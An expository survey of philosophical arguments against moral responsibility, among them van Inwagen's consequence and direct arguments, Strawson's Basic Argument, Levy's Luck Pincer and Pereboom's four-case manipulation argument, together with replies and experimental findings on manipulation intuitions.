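In 1996 Thomas McKay and David Johnson found a counterexample to rule β. They first showed that rules α and β together imply that if nobody has a choice about p, and nobody has a choice about q, then nobody has a choice about "p and q". Suppose you could have tossed a coin but did not. The coin did not land heads, and you had no choice about that, because you cannot make a coin land heads. For the same reason, you had no choice about its not landing tails. But you did have a choice about its landing neither, because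 you could have tossed it. Rule α is hard to doubt, so rule β must be invalid.

Van Inwagen repaired the argument by changing what N means. On the new definition, N p means that p is true and nobody has ever been able to do anything such that, if he did it, p *might* be false. If you had tossed the coin, it might have landed heads, so N no longer applies to "the coin did not land heads" and the counterexample fails. Hausmann argues that the new rule β follows from standard principles about what would happen if things were different. *Revisiting McKay and Johnson's counterexample to (β)* (2022) also defends the old rule, at least on Robert Stalnaker's theory of such "if" statements.

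The dispute is now about the premises. In a deterministic world, if Peter had not hurt Anna, either the past or the laws of nature would have been different. The philosopher David Lewis argued that Peter cannot break a law of nature, but he may be able to do something that would mean some law had been slightly different. Other compatibilists say something similar about the past.

Van Inwagen rejects both replies. In *Ginet's Principle* (2025) he defends Carl Ginet's view that our freedom is only the freedom to add to the past we have been given, though he concedes that he does not expect to convince people who deny it. The argument makes clear an unwelcome consequence of compatibilism, but a compatibilist who draws Lewis's distinction can accept it.

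### Transferring the lack of responsibility

Even a sound consequence argument would not show that determinism rules out responsibility, because Frankfurt's followers deny that responsibility requires the ability to do otherwise. Van Inwagen's book therefore includes another argument, the direct argument, which does not mention that ability. It has the same seven lines as the consequence argument, with "NR" in place of "N". "NR p" means that p is true and that nobody is, or ever has been, even partly morally responsible for the fact that p.

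Rule A is that nobody is responsible for a necessary truth. Rule B is that if nobody is responsible for p, and nobody is responsible for the fact that if p then q, then nobody is responsible for q. The premises are that nobody is responsible for the remote past or for the laws of nature. It follows that if determinism is true, nobody is even partly responsible for anything.

Van Inwagen supported rule B with examples. Suppose nobody is responsible for the fact that a cobra bit John on his thirtieth birthday, or for the fact that if it bit him that day, he died that day. Then it seems nobody is responsible for his dying that day. Van Inwagen admitted that he could not prove the rule and challenged his critics to find a counterexample.

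Ravizza (1994), in *Semi-Compatibilism and the Transfer of Non-Responsibility*, responded to the challenge with a variation on Frankfurt's example. Betty, a double agent, sets off explosives, starting an avalanche that destroys an enemy base. Her commanders doubted her loyalty, so they had hidden another soldier, Ralph, on the mountain to start an avalanche in time if she did not. Betty is not responsible for Ralph's being there, or for the fact that if he is there, the base will be destroyed. But she is responsible for the base's destruction, because she caused it.

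Strictly, this is a counterexample only to a rule about Betty alone, because Rule B requires that *nobody* be responsible for Ralph's presence, and her commanders may be. Ravizza then meets this requirement by replacing Ralph with erosion. If Betty had not used her explosives, loose ice and rock would have started a natural avalanche and destroyed the base at the same time. Nobody is responsible for the erosion or for what it would lead to, but Betty is still responsible for destroying the base.

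Defenders of the direct argument can repair rule B by limiting it to cases with only one path to the outcome. The base faced two threats, Betty's explosives and the erosion that nobody was responsible for, and it was the explosives that destroyed it. In a deterministic world, the causes that ensure a person's action normally work through her own deliberation, so there is only one path.

Michael McKenna challenges the limited rule, objecting that van Inwagen's examples do not involve a normal person deliberating, which is the kind of case in dispute. A compatibilist might accept that lack of responsibility passes from a snakebite to the death it causes, but deny that it passes through someone's decision to murder.

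In reply, Widerker and Schnall describe an officer whose subordinate, Jones, calls in sick. Later the officer sees Jones's double enjoying himself on the beach and, after some thought, decides to reprimand Jones. The officer is not to blame for his mistaken belief or for its leading him to reprimand Jones, so he is not to blame for the reprimand. The officer does deliberate normally in this example. But a compatibilist can explain why he is blameless by pointing out that he did not know Jones was innocent, an ordinary excuse that a murderer who knows what he is doing does not have.

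The direct argument also has trouble avoiding all appeal to the ability to do otherwise. Widerker and Schnall imagine a man who could suspend a law of nature to prevent a tragedy and, for bad reasons, chooses not to. He did not create the law, but he is to blame for the tragedy. This suggests that the rest of us are not responsible for the laws partly because we cannot do anything about them. They still think the argument survives most objections, and Beck also defends it in *The Direct Argument Is a Prima Facie Threat to Compatibilism*. The argument lets a skeptic bypass Frankfurt's challenge, but it depends on a rule that compatibilists have reason to reject in the very cases where she needs it.

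### Fischer and Waller separate the two

Fischer's position, semicompatibilism, is that determinism is compatible with moral responsibility whether or not it is compatible with the ability to do otherwise. In *Moral Responsibility and the Metaphysics of Free Will*, he agrees with van Inwagen that there is "a very potent argument" against the ability to do otherwise in a deterministic world, but he denies that responsibility requires that ability.

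Fischer uses a driving-school car with two sets of controls to illustrate the kind of control he thinks responsibility does require. A learner steers to the right. If she had tried to go anywhere else, the instructor would have taken over and steered to the right himself. She could not have made the car go anywhere else, but she did guide it to the right. Fischer and Ravizza argue that a person has this "guidance control" over an action if the process that produced it is her own and is suitably responsive to reasons. Determinism doesn't prevent that, so Fischer thinks that whether we are responsible does not depend on what physicists discover.

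Fischer is simply a compatibilist on Pereboom's definition of free will, provided that the responsibility he defends includes basic desert. If he is right, a skeptic cannot establish that nobody deserves blame just by proving that determined people lack alternatives. She has to show that guidance control is not enough, either because lack of responsibility transfers through normal deliberation or because something is wrong with how people come to have their values and reasons.

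Bruce Waller reverses Fischer's position, holding that we have free will but that nobody is morally responsible. In *Against Moral Responsibility* (2011) he treats free will as a natural ability that we share with other animals. A white-footed mouse that knows a good route to food still sometimes tries other routes, which helps it when conditions change. People explore their options with far more intelligence, but Waller thinks that exploring options requires no miraculous power and makes neither mice nor people deserve blame.

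Waller and Pereboom disagree mostly about the term "free will", since Pereboom does not deny that people explore options and choose between them. But the choice of term affects how a compatibilist can argue. If she points out that people deliberate, respond to reasons and act on their own values, Waller can agree and ask why that makes blame fair. He thinks it does not, because people start with unequal abilities to deliberate and choose well, and those differences are due to luck.

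## The regress argument and the argument from luck, 1986 to 2011

Waller's point about unequal starting abilities does not depend on determinism, because nobody chooses the abilities he is born with, even if determinism is false. Galen Strawson and Neil Levy also argued for skepticism without relying on determinism, Strawson in *Freedom and Belief* (1986), with what he calls the Basic Argument, and Levy in *Hard Luck* (2011).

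### The Basic Argument

In its shortest form, the argument is that nobody is truly responsible for what he does, because he would have to be the cause of himself in certain mental respects, and nothing can be the cause of itself. Nietzsche had already ridiculed self-causation in *Beyond Good and Evil* (1886), calling it "the best self-contradiction that has been conceived so far". He compared people who want to bear the whole responsibility for their actions to Baron Münchhausen, who claimed to have pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair.

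Strawson (1994), in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, gives a longer version in ten steps.

1. The actions that matter here are those a person performs for a reason, as opposed to reflexes and mindless habits.
2. When she acts for a reason, what she does depends on how she is mentally.
3. So to be truly responsible for what she does, she must be truly responsible for how she is mentally, at least in certain respects.
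4. To be truly responsible for that, she must have consciously chosen to be that way and succeeded in making herself so.
5. She could make such a choice only if she already had some preferences, values or ideals to choose by. Strawson calls these principles of choice P1.
6. So she must also be truly responsible for having P1.
7. For that, she must have consciously chosen P1.
8. She could have chosen P1 only if she already had other principles, P2, to choose by.
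9. The same is true of P2, and so on, so she would have to complete an infinite series of choices.
10. Nobody can do that, so true moral responsibility is impossible.

None of these steps involves determinism. If chance shaped part of someone's character, Strawson argues, she is no more responsible for the chance events than for her genes. The Information Philosopher's *Galen Strawson on Free Will*, which reprints an encyclopedia article by him, adds that reincarnation would only move the problem back to an earlier life.

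Strawson reports that the argument convinces almost all his students and that only two had rejected it in fifteen years. Both were religious and argued that we know too little to rule out a kind of true responsibility that we cannot understand. Philosophers have been much harder to persuade.

### A man who reforms his temper

Suppose Peter has a violent temper, and one evening he hits Anna. He did not choose the temper, which he already had as a small boy. Afterwards he is ashamed, so he takes a course on controlling anger, practises for two years and becomes a patient man. He now seems to meet the condition in step 4, since he consciously chose to be patient and succeeded.

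The regress starts at step 6. Peter chose to change because he was capable of shame and cared more about Anna than about his pride, so to be responsible for that choice he must also be responsible for those traits. Perhaps he developed a conscience on purpose at fifteen, because he admired a teacher who had one. Then he must also be responsible for admiring that teacher rather than the school bully. After a few more steps we reach a child who has not yet chosen anything about himself.

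Peter's brother Paul has the same temper but felt no shame about it and never took the course. Strawson answers the natural view that Peter deserves credit for his effort by arguing that Peter was lucky to have a character that disposed him to make it. Sam Harris later made this reply popular. Strawson allows that people can change themselves, but denies that they can do it in a way that makes them ultimately responsible for the result.

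Some philosophers describe a self that is separate from a person's character, considers his desires and then decides freely. Strawson answers that this self must also decide as it does because of the way it is, or else partly by chance, so we can ask whether it is responsible for being that way. He therefore thinks true responsibility is impossible, while Pereboom thinks agent causation could make it possible if it existed. An agent-causal libertarian will say that Strawson assumes what he needs to prove, namely that a decision must come from either a fixed nature or chance.

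### Responsibility for what lies behind an act

John Martin Fischer objects that the argument requires "total control" for responsibility. A person has total control over an action only if she controls everything necessary for it to happen. Nobody could have hit or helped anyone last night if the sun had gone out or a meteorite had destroyed the earth, and nobody controls such events. We could therefore dismiss a requirement of total control as absurd.

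Michael Istvan replied in 2011 that Strawson's argument requires much less. Peter has to be responsible only for the part of his mind that explains why he hit Anna, not for the sun. Robert Hartman, in *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson's Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, rejects the Basic Argument but agrees with Istvan on this point. Step 3 includes the qualification "in certain respects", so Fischer's objection does not apply to it.

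Randolph Clarke and Alfred Mele deny step 3. They think an action can be up to a person even if nothing about how she is mentally was up to her, and Mele points out that many theories of free action are attempts to explain how this is possible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Istvan answers that it is very hard to believe someone could be responsible for an action when no factor contributing to it was up to her.

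Istvan's answer will move people who already find step 3 plausible, but it comes close to restating that step. People can acquire some things without already having something of the same kind, as everyone who speaks fluent French began life speaking no language. Hartman thinks responsibility develops in a similar way. Once a child can understand and act on moral reasons, she is slightly responsible for what she does. Her actions shape her character, so she becomes slightly responsible for her character too. This makes her more responsible for her later actions, until she is fully responsible.

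A skeptic can reply that fairness matters for punishment, though not for fluency. At seven, Peter and Paul may have been equally good at understanding reasons and differed only in which reasons moved them. If that difference was not up to them, Hartman needs to explain how acting on it could make one of them deserve to suffer more than the other. He can say that acting on it with normal capacities is enough, but that is the view the skeptic finds unfair.

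Strawson claims more unfairness than his argument needs. He says that punishing people for their actions is exactly as just as punishing them for the natural color of their hair. But unlike his hair color, Peter's conduct can change when someone gives him a good reason. Strawson would say that Peter was lucky to have this ability too, which is true, but it doesn't make the two cases alike.

### Whether the standard is too high

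Strawson's talk of heaven and hell makes his standard look higher than ordinary blame requires, but he also defines ultimate responsibility less dramatically, as existing if and only if punishment and reward can be fair without any practical justification. This is close to basic desert, and Hartman accepts that the argument is aimed at basic desert and doesn't need to mention hell.

A more serious question is whether basic desert requires people to have made themselves. To show that ordinary thought includes this requirement, Strawson points out that several believers in responsibility have accepted it. Kant, for example, wrote that a man must make himself good or evil by his own free choice, because otherwise he could not be held responsible for being either. Strawson concedes that most people have never thought about it, but suggests that they feel vaguely answerable for their characters.

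Hartman replies that ordinary opinions about moral responsibility conflict. If two people drive equally recklessly and only one of them hits and kills a pedestrian, most of us blame that driver more, although the two differed only in luck. If one citizen helps a beggar because he had a good upbringing, and another walks past because he had a bad one, we praise the first. Yet we are also drawn to what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* calls the Control Principle, that people can be morally judged only for what they control. Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel made this conflict famous in the 1970s. Hartman concludes that Strawson cannot support step 3 just by appealing to common sense, since common sense also contradicts it.

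That leaves a stalemate, which is worse for Strawson than for some other skeptics because he wants to prove that responsibility is impossible. A skeptic who thinks harsh punishment requires a strong case for desert could be content to show that our intuitions conflict.

Hartman also tries to explain why step 3 seems so plausible. We notice that some people were formed by terrible luck. The philosopher Susan Wolf's fictional character JoJo, for example, is raised by his father, a sadistic dictator, to admire torture. We think JoJo is less to blame than an ordinary torturer, and infer that any trait a person did not choose reduces his responsibility. Hartman thinks this inference is a mistake, because JoJo is less to blame only insofar as his upbringing damaged his ability to understand moral reasons. Most unchosen traits, such as a liking for green curry, do no such damage, and some, such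 as the ability to understand moral reasons, make responsibility possible. He admits that this explains the appeal of step 3 without showing it to be false, since the same trait could be necessary for responsibility in one way and rule it out in another.

Matthew Talbert suspects a different confusion. He says that being the ultimate source of something is a fact about causes, and that Strawson has not shown why true blameworthiness should consist in such a fact.

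Griffin Klemick, in *Two Sorts of Self-Creation*, asks what we would gain by creating ourselves. Before its first choice, a self-made self would have no values or desires, so it would have no way of telling good from bad and no reason to choose anything. If it happened to choose kindness, that would look more like luck than an achievement. Strawson can accept this, because he thinks self-creation makes no sense, but it counts against step 3. If creating yourself from nothing would not make you deserve anything, it is odd to say that you don't deserve blame because you didn't create yourself.

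### Levy's two kinds of luck

Levy writes, "It is not ontology that rules out free will, it is luck." He does not require self-creation for free will, and he does not think determinism threatens it. His argument depends on a careful definition of luck, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out.

An event is *chancy* luck for someone if it matters to her, she lacks direct control over it, and it fails to happen in many nearby possible worlds (ways things could easily have gone). Winning a lottery is the standard example. The more an event matters, the smaller the share of nearby worlds in which it must fail to happen to count as chancy luck. She has direct control over an event if she can bring it about, with high probability, by a simple action such as moving her hand, and knows that she can.

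Some luck is not chancy. A genius may owe her intelligence to genes she could not easily have lacked, but we still call her lucky. A trait is *non-chancy* luck if it matters to the person, she lacks direct control over it, and enough people in the relevant comparison group lack it or have it differently. Jesse Hill's *What's Luck Got to Do with the Luck Pincer?* reports Levy's example that a baby is not lucky to be cleverer than Levy's dog, because nearly all babies are.

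He also distinguishes luck by when it operates. *Constitutive* luck is luck in the traits and dispositions that make someone the kind of person she is, and it can be chancy or non-chancy. *Present* luck operates at or near the time of the action, for example through a passing mood or a stray thought, and it is always chancy. The definitions apply as follows to Peter on the night he hit Anna, supposing he had just spent two hours in a traffic jam.

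| Condition | Peter's temper | Peter's mood that night |
|---|---|---|
| Does it matter to him? | Yes, it damages his life | Yes, it helped to bring about the blow |
| Did he lack direct control over it? | Yes, no simple action would have given him a milder temper | Yes, he could not clear the road |
| Could it easily have been otherwise, or is it unusual? | It is unusual, since most people are milder | It could easily have been otherwise, if there had been no accident ahead |
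| Result | Non-chancy constitutive luck | Chancy present luck |

In what he calls the Luck Pincer, Levy argues that every morally significant act involves constitutive luck, present luck or both, and that each kind of luck removes moral responsibility. He concludes that nobody is responsible for any morally significant act. In Peter's case, the cause of the blow was constitutive luck if his temper alone explains it, or present luck if his temper left open whether he would strike and the traffic settled it.

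Many compatibilists think that a person can take responsibility for her character by reflecting on it and changing it over time. Levy answers that "we cannot undo the effects of luck with more luck". Peter took the anger course either because he was the sort of man who feels ashamed, which was constitutive luck, or because a chance event pushed him towards it, such as noticing a poster at the right moment, which was present luck. His reform therefore cannot make him responsible for a character that luck gave him. Levy thinks the same reasoning applies to libertarians, because the undetermined events they place just before a decision add more present luck.

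### Objections to the Luck Pincer

Hartman attacks the first premise with the case of Jane, whose family of thieves brought her up to steal. She sees an unguarded wallet and takes it. Reaching for a wallet is a simple action that she knows will succeed, so she has direct control over the theft. By Levy's definition, the theft is therefore not a matter of luck. Levy concedes that she has direct control but replies that her reasons for stealing came from her upbringing, which was bad luck.

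Hill tries to find a case that doesn't involve an unusual upbringing. Smith, a normal person with a phone, comes across an injured man when nobody else is around and calls an ambulance. He has direct control over making the call, and he would make it in almost every nearby possible world, so his making it is not chancy luck. Nearly everyone has the modest empathy it takes, so his having it is not non-chancy luck either. Levy holds that a person deserves no praise for doing what enough other people would also have done. Hill rejects this, and it does seem wrong, because a man who saves a life can deserve thanks even if most of his neighbors would have saved it too.

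Peter's case shows a problem with defining luck by comparison. If everyone had Peter's temper, he would not be unlucky by Levy's definition, but he would have no more control over it than he has now. A skeptic should not want Peter's guilt to depend on how many other people are hot-tempered. She should say instead that Peter is not responsible because he lacks control over where his character comes from, whether or not his temper is common. But then she is relying on Strawson's argument again, including the disputed step 3.

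Steven Hales doubts the whole idea of moral luck because he thinks philosophers have no good theory of luck. This is also a bigger problem for Levy than for Strawson, who can make his argument without the word "luck".

Hill objects to the second premise, arguing that luck can reduce credit without removing it. Ginny gives a large sum to a good charity partly because she happened to pass an advertisement, and she gives in 70 percent of nearby worlds. Neil gives the same amount and does so in 95 percent of nearby worlds. Neil may deserve more praise, but Ginny acted on reasons she understood and endorsed, and Hill sees no reason to say she deserves none.

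Levy's reason is that responsibility is contrastive. Ginny is responsible for giving only if she is responsible for giving *rather than* not giving, and if luck is essential to explaining that difference, she is not responsible at all. Andrew Bailey, in a review of *Hard Luck*, finds this claim striking and notes that Levy makes it mainly in footnotes. He asks why someone can't deserve something for doing one thing unless they also deserve it for doing that thing rather than another. Brian Garrett imagines giving a dollar to one person in a crowded street without knowing why he chose that person. He would still be responsible for giving. But he has no moral reason to prefer one stranger to another, and Levy is concerned with choices between good and bad options. It would be more natural to doubt Garrett's responsibility if chance decided whether he gave the dollar or stole one.

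Gregg Caruso defends the second premise by appealing to fairness. Two people do not deserve different treatment unless some difference between them makes them deserve it, and a difference due to luck cannot make them deserve it. Hill's counterexample is the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, who was born with an extraordinary memory. His memory was luck, but he also spent years learning the game, and he beats other grandmasters who have exceptional memories too. Daniel Dennett makes a similar point against Caruso in their book *Just Deserts* (2021), saying that evolution has made us skilled as well as lucky.

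Caruso can agree that Carlsen's best moves express his own talent and work, as Einstein's ideas did, and still deny that Carlsen deserves a reward for them in the basic sense. Hartman has a better objection. Levy accepts that determinism alone does not take away control. If Peter can be in control even when causes fix everything he does, it is hard to see why he would lose control just because some of those causes were unusual or could easily have been different. Levy answered that luck undermines responsibility directly, but this does not explain how.

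### Blameless ignorance

Levy also gives an argument that does not depend on his definition of luck. To be blameworthy, he says, a person must understand how the outcome depends on what she does and appreciate why it matters, unless she is to blame for not understanding. A surgeon in the 16th century who killed a patient by operating with dirty hands was not to blame, because nobody yet knew about germs. A mother who gives peanut butter to a visiting child with an allergy to it is also not to blame if the text message telling her about the allergy never reached her.

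These are ordinary excuses, but Levy extends them to ignorance about morality. He thinks we can blame a slave owner for sincerely believing that slavery is right only if the owner earlier had a chance to learn better and freely passed it up, knowing that he should not. Such occasions are rare. A person with bad moral views usually has no reason, given what he believes, to question them, so Levy thinks it would be unfair to blame him for not doing so.

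Some critics deny that such occasions are rare. William FitzPatrick argues that people can be at fault for their ignorance even if they never knowingly passed up a chance to learn. In *Neil Levy's 'Luck Pincer' against compatibilism about moral responsibility*, Besedin (2021) thinks this general approach is right but finds problems in FitzPatrick's version. If the slave owner believes what suits him because he is arrogant and lazy, his ignorance looks less innocent than the surgeon's. Levy would answer that the slave owner did not choose to be arrogant or lazy.

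Talbert goes further and argues that we can blame the slave owner for what he does even if he is not to blame for his ignorance. The surgeon was trying to save his patient and would have washed his hands if he had known. The slave owner can see that the people he whips are in pain, and he whips them anyway. His ignorance consists largely in not caring about them enough, which is what we blame him for.

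Even if Levy is right about the slave owner, ignorance excuses only people who do not know that they are doing wrong, and Peter knew that he should not hit Anna. For people who act against their own judgment, Levy has to rely on luck again. He argues that either their self-control was overwhelmed or they gave in through bad present luck.

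## Pereboom's case for hard incompatibilism, from 1995

Derk Pereboom argues by elimination, whereas Strawson and Levy each tried to cover every case with a single argument. He tries to refute each theory on which people could deserve blame in the basic sense, and concludes that none is left. As Caruso explains in *Précis of Derk Pereboom’s Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life*, the theories are compatibilism, agent causation and libertarian theories without agent causation. Pereboom's best-known argument, against compatibilism, first appeared in a 1995 article. He built the rest of the case around it in *Living without Free Will* (2001) and revised it in *Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life* (2014).

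### Joe's tax return

Pereboom holds that responsibility depends on the source of an action, not on whether the person could have done otherwise. To defend this view, he designed a version of Frankfurt's example that avoids Widerker and Ginet's dilemma about how the intervener knows what the person will decide.

Joe is thinking of claiming a tax deduction that he knows is illegal. He could decide against it only for moral reasons, and only after giving those reasons a certain amount of attention. He can give them that much attention whenever he likes, though he might still decide to cheat afterwards. Without his knowledge, a neuroscientist has put a device in his brain that would make him decide to cheat if it detected that much attention. Joe never gives the moral reasons that much attention, and he decides to cheat on his own.

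Nothing determines Joe's decision, because he could have started to think harder at any moment, so an incompatibilist cannot excuse him by saying that his decision was determined. But the device made it impossible for him to decide against cheating. Thinking harder would have triggered the device, which would have excused him. Joe had no idea of this, and Pereboom holds that an alternative can explain why someone is to blame only if that person has some sense that taking it would leave them blameless.

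A critic can object that Joe could and should have thought harder. That would make him guilty of thoughtlessness, but most of us also blame him for deciding to cheat. If that blame is justified, Pereboom can set aside the consequence argument and ask only where decisions come from.

### Four versions of a murder

Pereboom's argument against compatibilism uses four versions of a story in which Professor Plum murders Ms. White for personal gain. In all four, Plum meets the main conditions that compatibilists have proposed for responsibility.

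- He acts in character, since he often puts his own interests first, and no irresistible desire drives him. These conditions go back to David Hume.
- He wants to kill White, and he also wants to act on that desire, as Frankfurt requires.
- He responds to reasons, as Fischer and Ravizza require. If he had expected the murder to cost him more, he would not have committed it.
- He can understand moral reasons and act on them, as Jay Wallace requires, and he usually does so when he has little to gain by ignoring them.

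The versions differ in what causes him to decide as he does.

1. Neuroscientists can alter Plum's brain by radio. In the 2001 version they produce his every mental state from moment to moment. In the 2014 version they press a button just before he starts to think about White. This makes his reasoning strongly selfish and guarantees that he will decide to kill her, which he would not have done otherwise.
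2. Neuroscientists programmed Plum at the beginning of his life to reason selfishly much of the time, intending that this would lead him to kill White in exactly these circumstances.
3. No neuroscientists are involved. Plum's community trained him to be selfish, and finished the training before he was old enough to resist it.
4. Plum had a normal upbringing in a deterministic universe. The past and the laws of nature cause him to reason selfishly and kill White.

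Pereboom expects us to judge that Plum is not responsible when the neuroscientists press the button. He then challenges compatibilists to find a difference that would make Plum responsible in one of the other versions. Programming takes effect after decades rather than seconds, but a delay does not seem to create responsibility. Strict training shapes Plum's reasoning as programming does, but by a different method. In the ordinary case nobody intended him to become selfish, but Pereboom thinks this does not matter either. If a machine that had formed by chance did to Plum what the neuroscientists did, Plum would still not seem responsible.

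In all four versions, factors beyond Plum's control determine his decision. Pereboom argues that this best explains why Plum is not responsible when the neuroscientists press the button. Since the same is true in the ordinary case, Pereboom concludes that Plum is not responsible there either, and neither is anyone else in a deterministic world.

An argument that moves by small steps can mislead. Removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap, but removing them all does. Pereboom's argument has some protection against this problem because Plum's decision is completely determined in every case, whether by neuroscientists or by the past and the laws of nature.

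Alfred Mele's zygote argument relies on only one comparison. De Marco and Cyr describe a version of it in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*. A goddess, Diana, knows the laws and complete state of her deterministic universe. She creates a zygote in a woman, Mary, knowing that it will grow into a man, Ernie, who will perform a certain action thirty years later. Many people think Ernie is not responsible for that action. But Diana never interferes with him after creating the zygote, and he seems to have as much control over his life as anyone else in that universe.

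### Running the cases backward

A *hard-line* reply to these arguments is that the manipulated person may be responsible. Michael McKenna starts with the ordinary case. He argues that if all we know is that earlier causes determined Plum's decision, it is not clear that Plum lacks responsibility. Pereboom himself insists that no relevant difference separates the ordinary case from strict training, training from programming, or programming from the button. McKenna concludes that it should also not be clear that Plum lacks responsibility when the neuroscientists press the button.

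Pereboom answers that there are two ways of being undecided. Someone may think nothing could settle whether Plum is responsible, and her doubt would then spread to the other cases, as McKenna says. But someone who is still inquiring is open to new considerations, and the button may be one. We normally judge wrongdoers without thinking about the hidden causes of their actions, and Pereboom thinks manipulation draws our attention to those causes.

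The argument works only for people who are more certain about the button case than about the ordinary case. Pereboom accepts this limitation in *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, where he calls the argument "not rationally coercive" and says that a compatibilist who judges the cases differently is not being irrational.

The hard line is most difficult to hold in another of Mele's cases. Sally is one of the kindest people on earth. While she sleeps, psychologists erase her values and replace them with those of Chuck, a man who enjoys killing and who deliberately made himself that way. Sally wakes up wanting to kill a neighbor she never liked, sees no good reason not to, and kills him that afternoon. Most of us would blame Chuck for his murders but not Sally for hers.

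McKenna holds that people changed like this are as responsible as anyone else for what they do afterwards. Unlike Chuck, though, they are not responsible for the character they act from. He compares them to new parents and religious converts, who sometimes change deeply in ways they didn't foresee or control. The comparison supports his view a little, but new parents usually keep most of their old values and can judge the new ones by them, while Sally has lost the values that would have made her horrified at herself.

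### Looking for a difference

*Soft-line* replies grant that the manipulated person is not responsible, but claim that he differs from ordinary people in some relevant way. Demetriou (2010), in *The Soft-Line Solution to Pereboom's Four-Case Argument*, argued against the version in which the neuroscientists produce Plum's every state. If they do that, Plum does not regulate his own behavior, so he fails the compatibilist conditions, but if he does regulate it, the neuroscientists have too little control over him to excuse him.

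Pereboom uses the button to answer objections of this kind. He compares its effect to that of bad news or a disgusting smell, which can briefly make people behave worse without stopping them from being agents. He also invents a unit of selfishness to show that Plum's motive is resistible. The neuroscientists calculate that 15 units are just enough to guarantee the murder, and they induce exactly 15. If Plum had just heard that a good journal had accepted his paper, the murder would have required 16 units, and he would not have killed White.

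These details make it harder to say that Plum has lost control, but they also make him look less innocent. We blame people who lash out after bad news, though perhaps a little less than usual. Pereboom expects some readers to waver, and reminds them that the neuroscientists knew 15 units would guarantee the murder. Others still think the button interferes too much with Plum's agency. Buckareff (2025), in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, argues that someone under direct manipulation is not acting intentionally at all.

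Fischer, in *Review of Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life, by Derk Pereboom*, offers two answers. One is that Plum may be responsible even when the neuroscientists press the button, as long as his urge to kill is resistible, though he would be much less blameworthy than an ordinary murderer. The other is that he is not responsible because the reasoning behind the murder was not his own. On the theory Fischer developed with Ravizza, people make their way of reasoning their own as they grow up, by learning to see themselves as the source of what they do and as fair targets for resentment. Plum did this with his normal reasoning but not with the reasoning the button produced. If the neuroscientists instead gave him only his starting dispositions, he had a lifetime to make his reasoning his own, and Fischer is inclined to call him responsible.

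Pereboom replies that if a single outside influence means that a person's reasoning is no longer his own, then bad news must have the same effect, and Fischer would have to excuse far too many people. Fischer admits that his account of ownership has gaps, but he doesn't think he needs a decisive victory. He compares compatibilists to a football team that starts the last quarter two touchdowns ahead and can lose that quarter and still win. The lead comes from the other advantages of his view, such as keeping responsibility safe from discoveries in physics, but a skeptic will not agree that these put him ahead.

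Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias tried to find a difference that applies even to Diana's case. Tierney and Glick explain in *Desperately Seeking Sourcehood* that Deery and Nahmias compare two men, Danny and Manny, who live identical lives and each keep a wallet containing $500. Danny's parents conceived him in the usual way, while Diana put together Manny's zygote so that he would keep the wallet.

Deery and Nahmias define the causal source of an event as the cause most robustly connected to it, meaning that the connection holds across the widest range of changes in the cause and the circumstances. Danny's decision is the source of his theft because he would have carried it out in rain or snow, whereas almost any change would have broken the connection between the theft and any event before his birth. Manny's decision is connected to his theft just as robustly, but Diana's decision is connected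 to it more robustly. A policeman walking by would have stopped Manny, but Diana would have foreseen the policeman and arranged the zygote differently. She is therefore the source of Manny's theft, and he is not responsible for it.

The usual rejoinder is to rewrite the case. Suppose a force field with no intentions had formed Manny's zygote by chance. The field would not have adjusted to the policeman, so Manny would be the source of his theft. Deery and Nahmias accept this and call him responsible, which is a hard-line reply. The same test would be awkward for them in a case that De Marco and Cyr discuss, in which an electromagnetic storm changes a kind woman, Natalie, in the way the psychologists changed Sally. If nobody intended the change, it is hard to see what besides Natalie could be the source of the murder she commits, but she seems no guiltier than Sally. McKenna prefers the hard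 line because he expects that, whatever condition a soft-line reply says the manipulated person lacks, Pereboom can write a new case in which the person meets it.

Tierney and Glick raise a different objection, using the case of a mafia boss who hires an assassin. The assassin's decision is more closely connected to the details of the murder, since he chooses the method and the day. The boss's decision is connected to the murder across more circumstances, because his money keeps the assassin working when things go wrong. Deery and Nahmias do not explain how to weigh these two kinds of robustness. Tierney and Glick argue that any weighting either gives the wrong verdict about who is responsible or undermines the reply to Diana's case.

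In a later paper, *Why the Manipulation Argument Fails*, Deery and Nahmias argue that determinism does not make perfect prediction possible in a world with laws like ours, so nobody could do what Diana does. But a manipulator may not need certainty. De Marco and Cyr mention cases with a small chance that the victim will pass out instead of acting. If he acts, he still seems not to be responsible.

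In such cases, victims of manipulation still seem not to be responsible, but this weakens Pereboom's explanation of why. Nothing determined the victim to act, so determination by outside factors cannot excuse him. Pereboom could say instead that people are not responsible for what comes from factors beyond their control, whether or not those factors determine it. That principle would be a problem for many libertarians as well as for compatibilists.

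### Experiments on manipulation

All these arguments rely on intuitions, which psychologists and philosophers have measured. Adam Feltz tested Pereboom's four cases on ordinary people in 2013. *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility* (Murray and Lombrozo, 2017) reports that his participants' ratings of free will, responsibility and blame differed significantly across the four cases. His participants also excused Plum significantly less when a brain tumor replaced the manipulators. This suggests that many people care about the manipulators' intentions, which Pereboom considers irrelevant.

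Murray and Lombrozo ran seven experiments to find out which part of manipulation excuses people. In each experiment, 480 participants recruited online in the United States each read one version of one of six stories. In one story, Cedric is having breakfast in Manhattan when a tourist who wants him dead drops a pill from the top of a skyscraper into a businessman's coffee. The drug makes the businessman desperate to kill someone, and he knocks a table into Cedric, killing him. In another version, a pigeon accidentally drops a nut into the coffee, and the businessman, who would rather kill someone than be scalded, knocks over the table to kill Cedric.

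Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the businessman was morally responsible, acted of his own free will, deserved blame and caused the death. Murray and Lombrozo averaged the four ratings. Across the six stories, the average was 3.52 when someone had manipulated the killer and 5.74 when an animal or object had triggered the killing. The ratings for free will alone averaged 2.64 and 5.62.

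These versions differ in more than one way, since the tourist intended the murder and also gave the businessman his motive. The later experiments changed one thing at a time. The table gives the ratings for a killer who meant to kill.

| What changed about the person who influenced the killer | Rating before the change | Rating after |
|---|---|---|
| He intended the killer's movement and did not merely foresee it | 5.83 | 5.47 |
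| He intended the death as well and did not merely foresee it | 5.44 | 4.87 |
| He planted the desire to kill in the killer's mind, where before he had only altered the surroundings | 5.42 | 3.63 |

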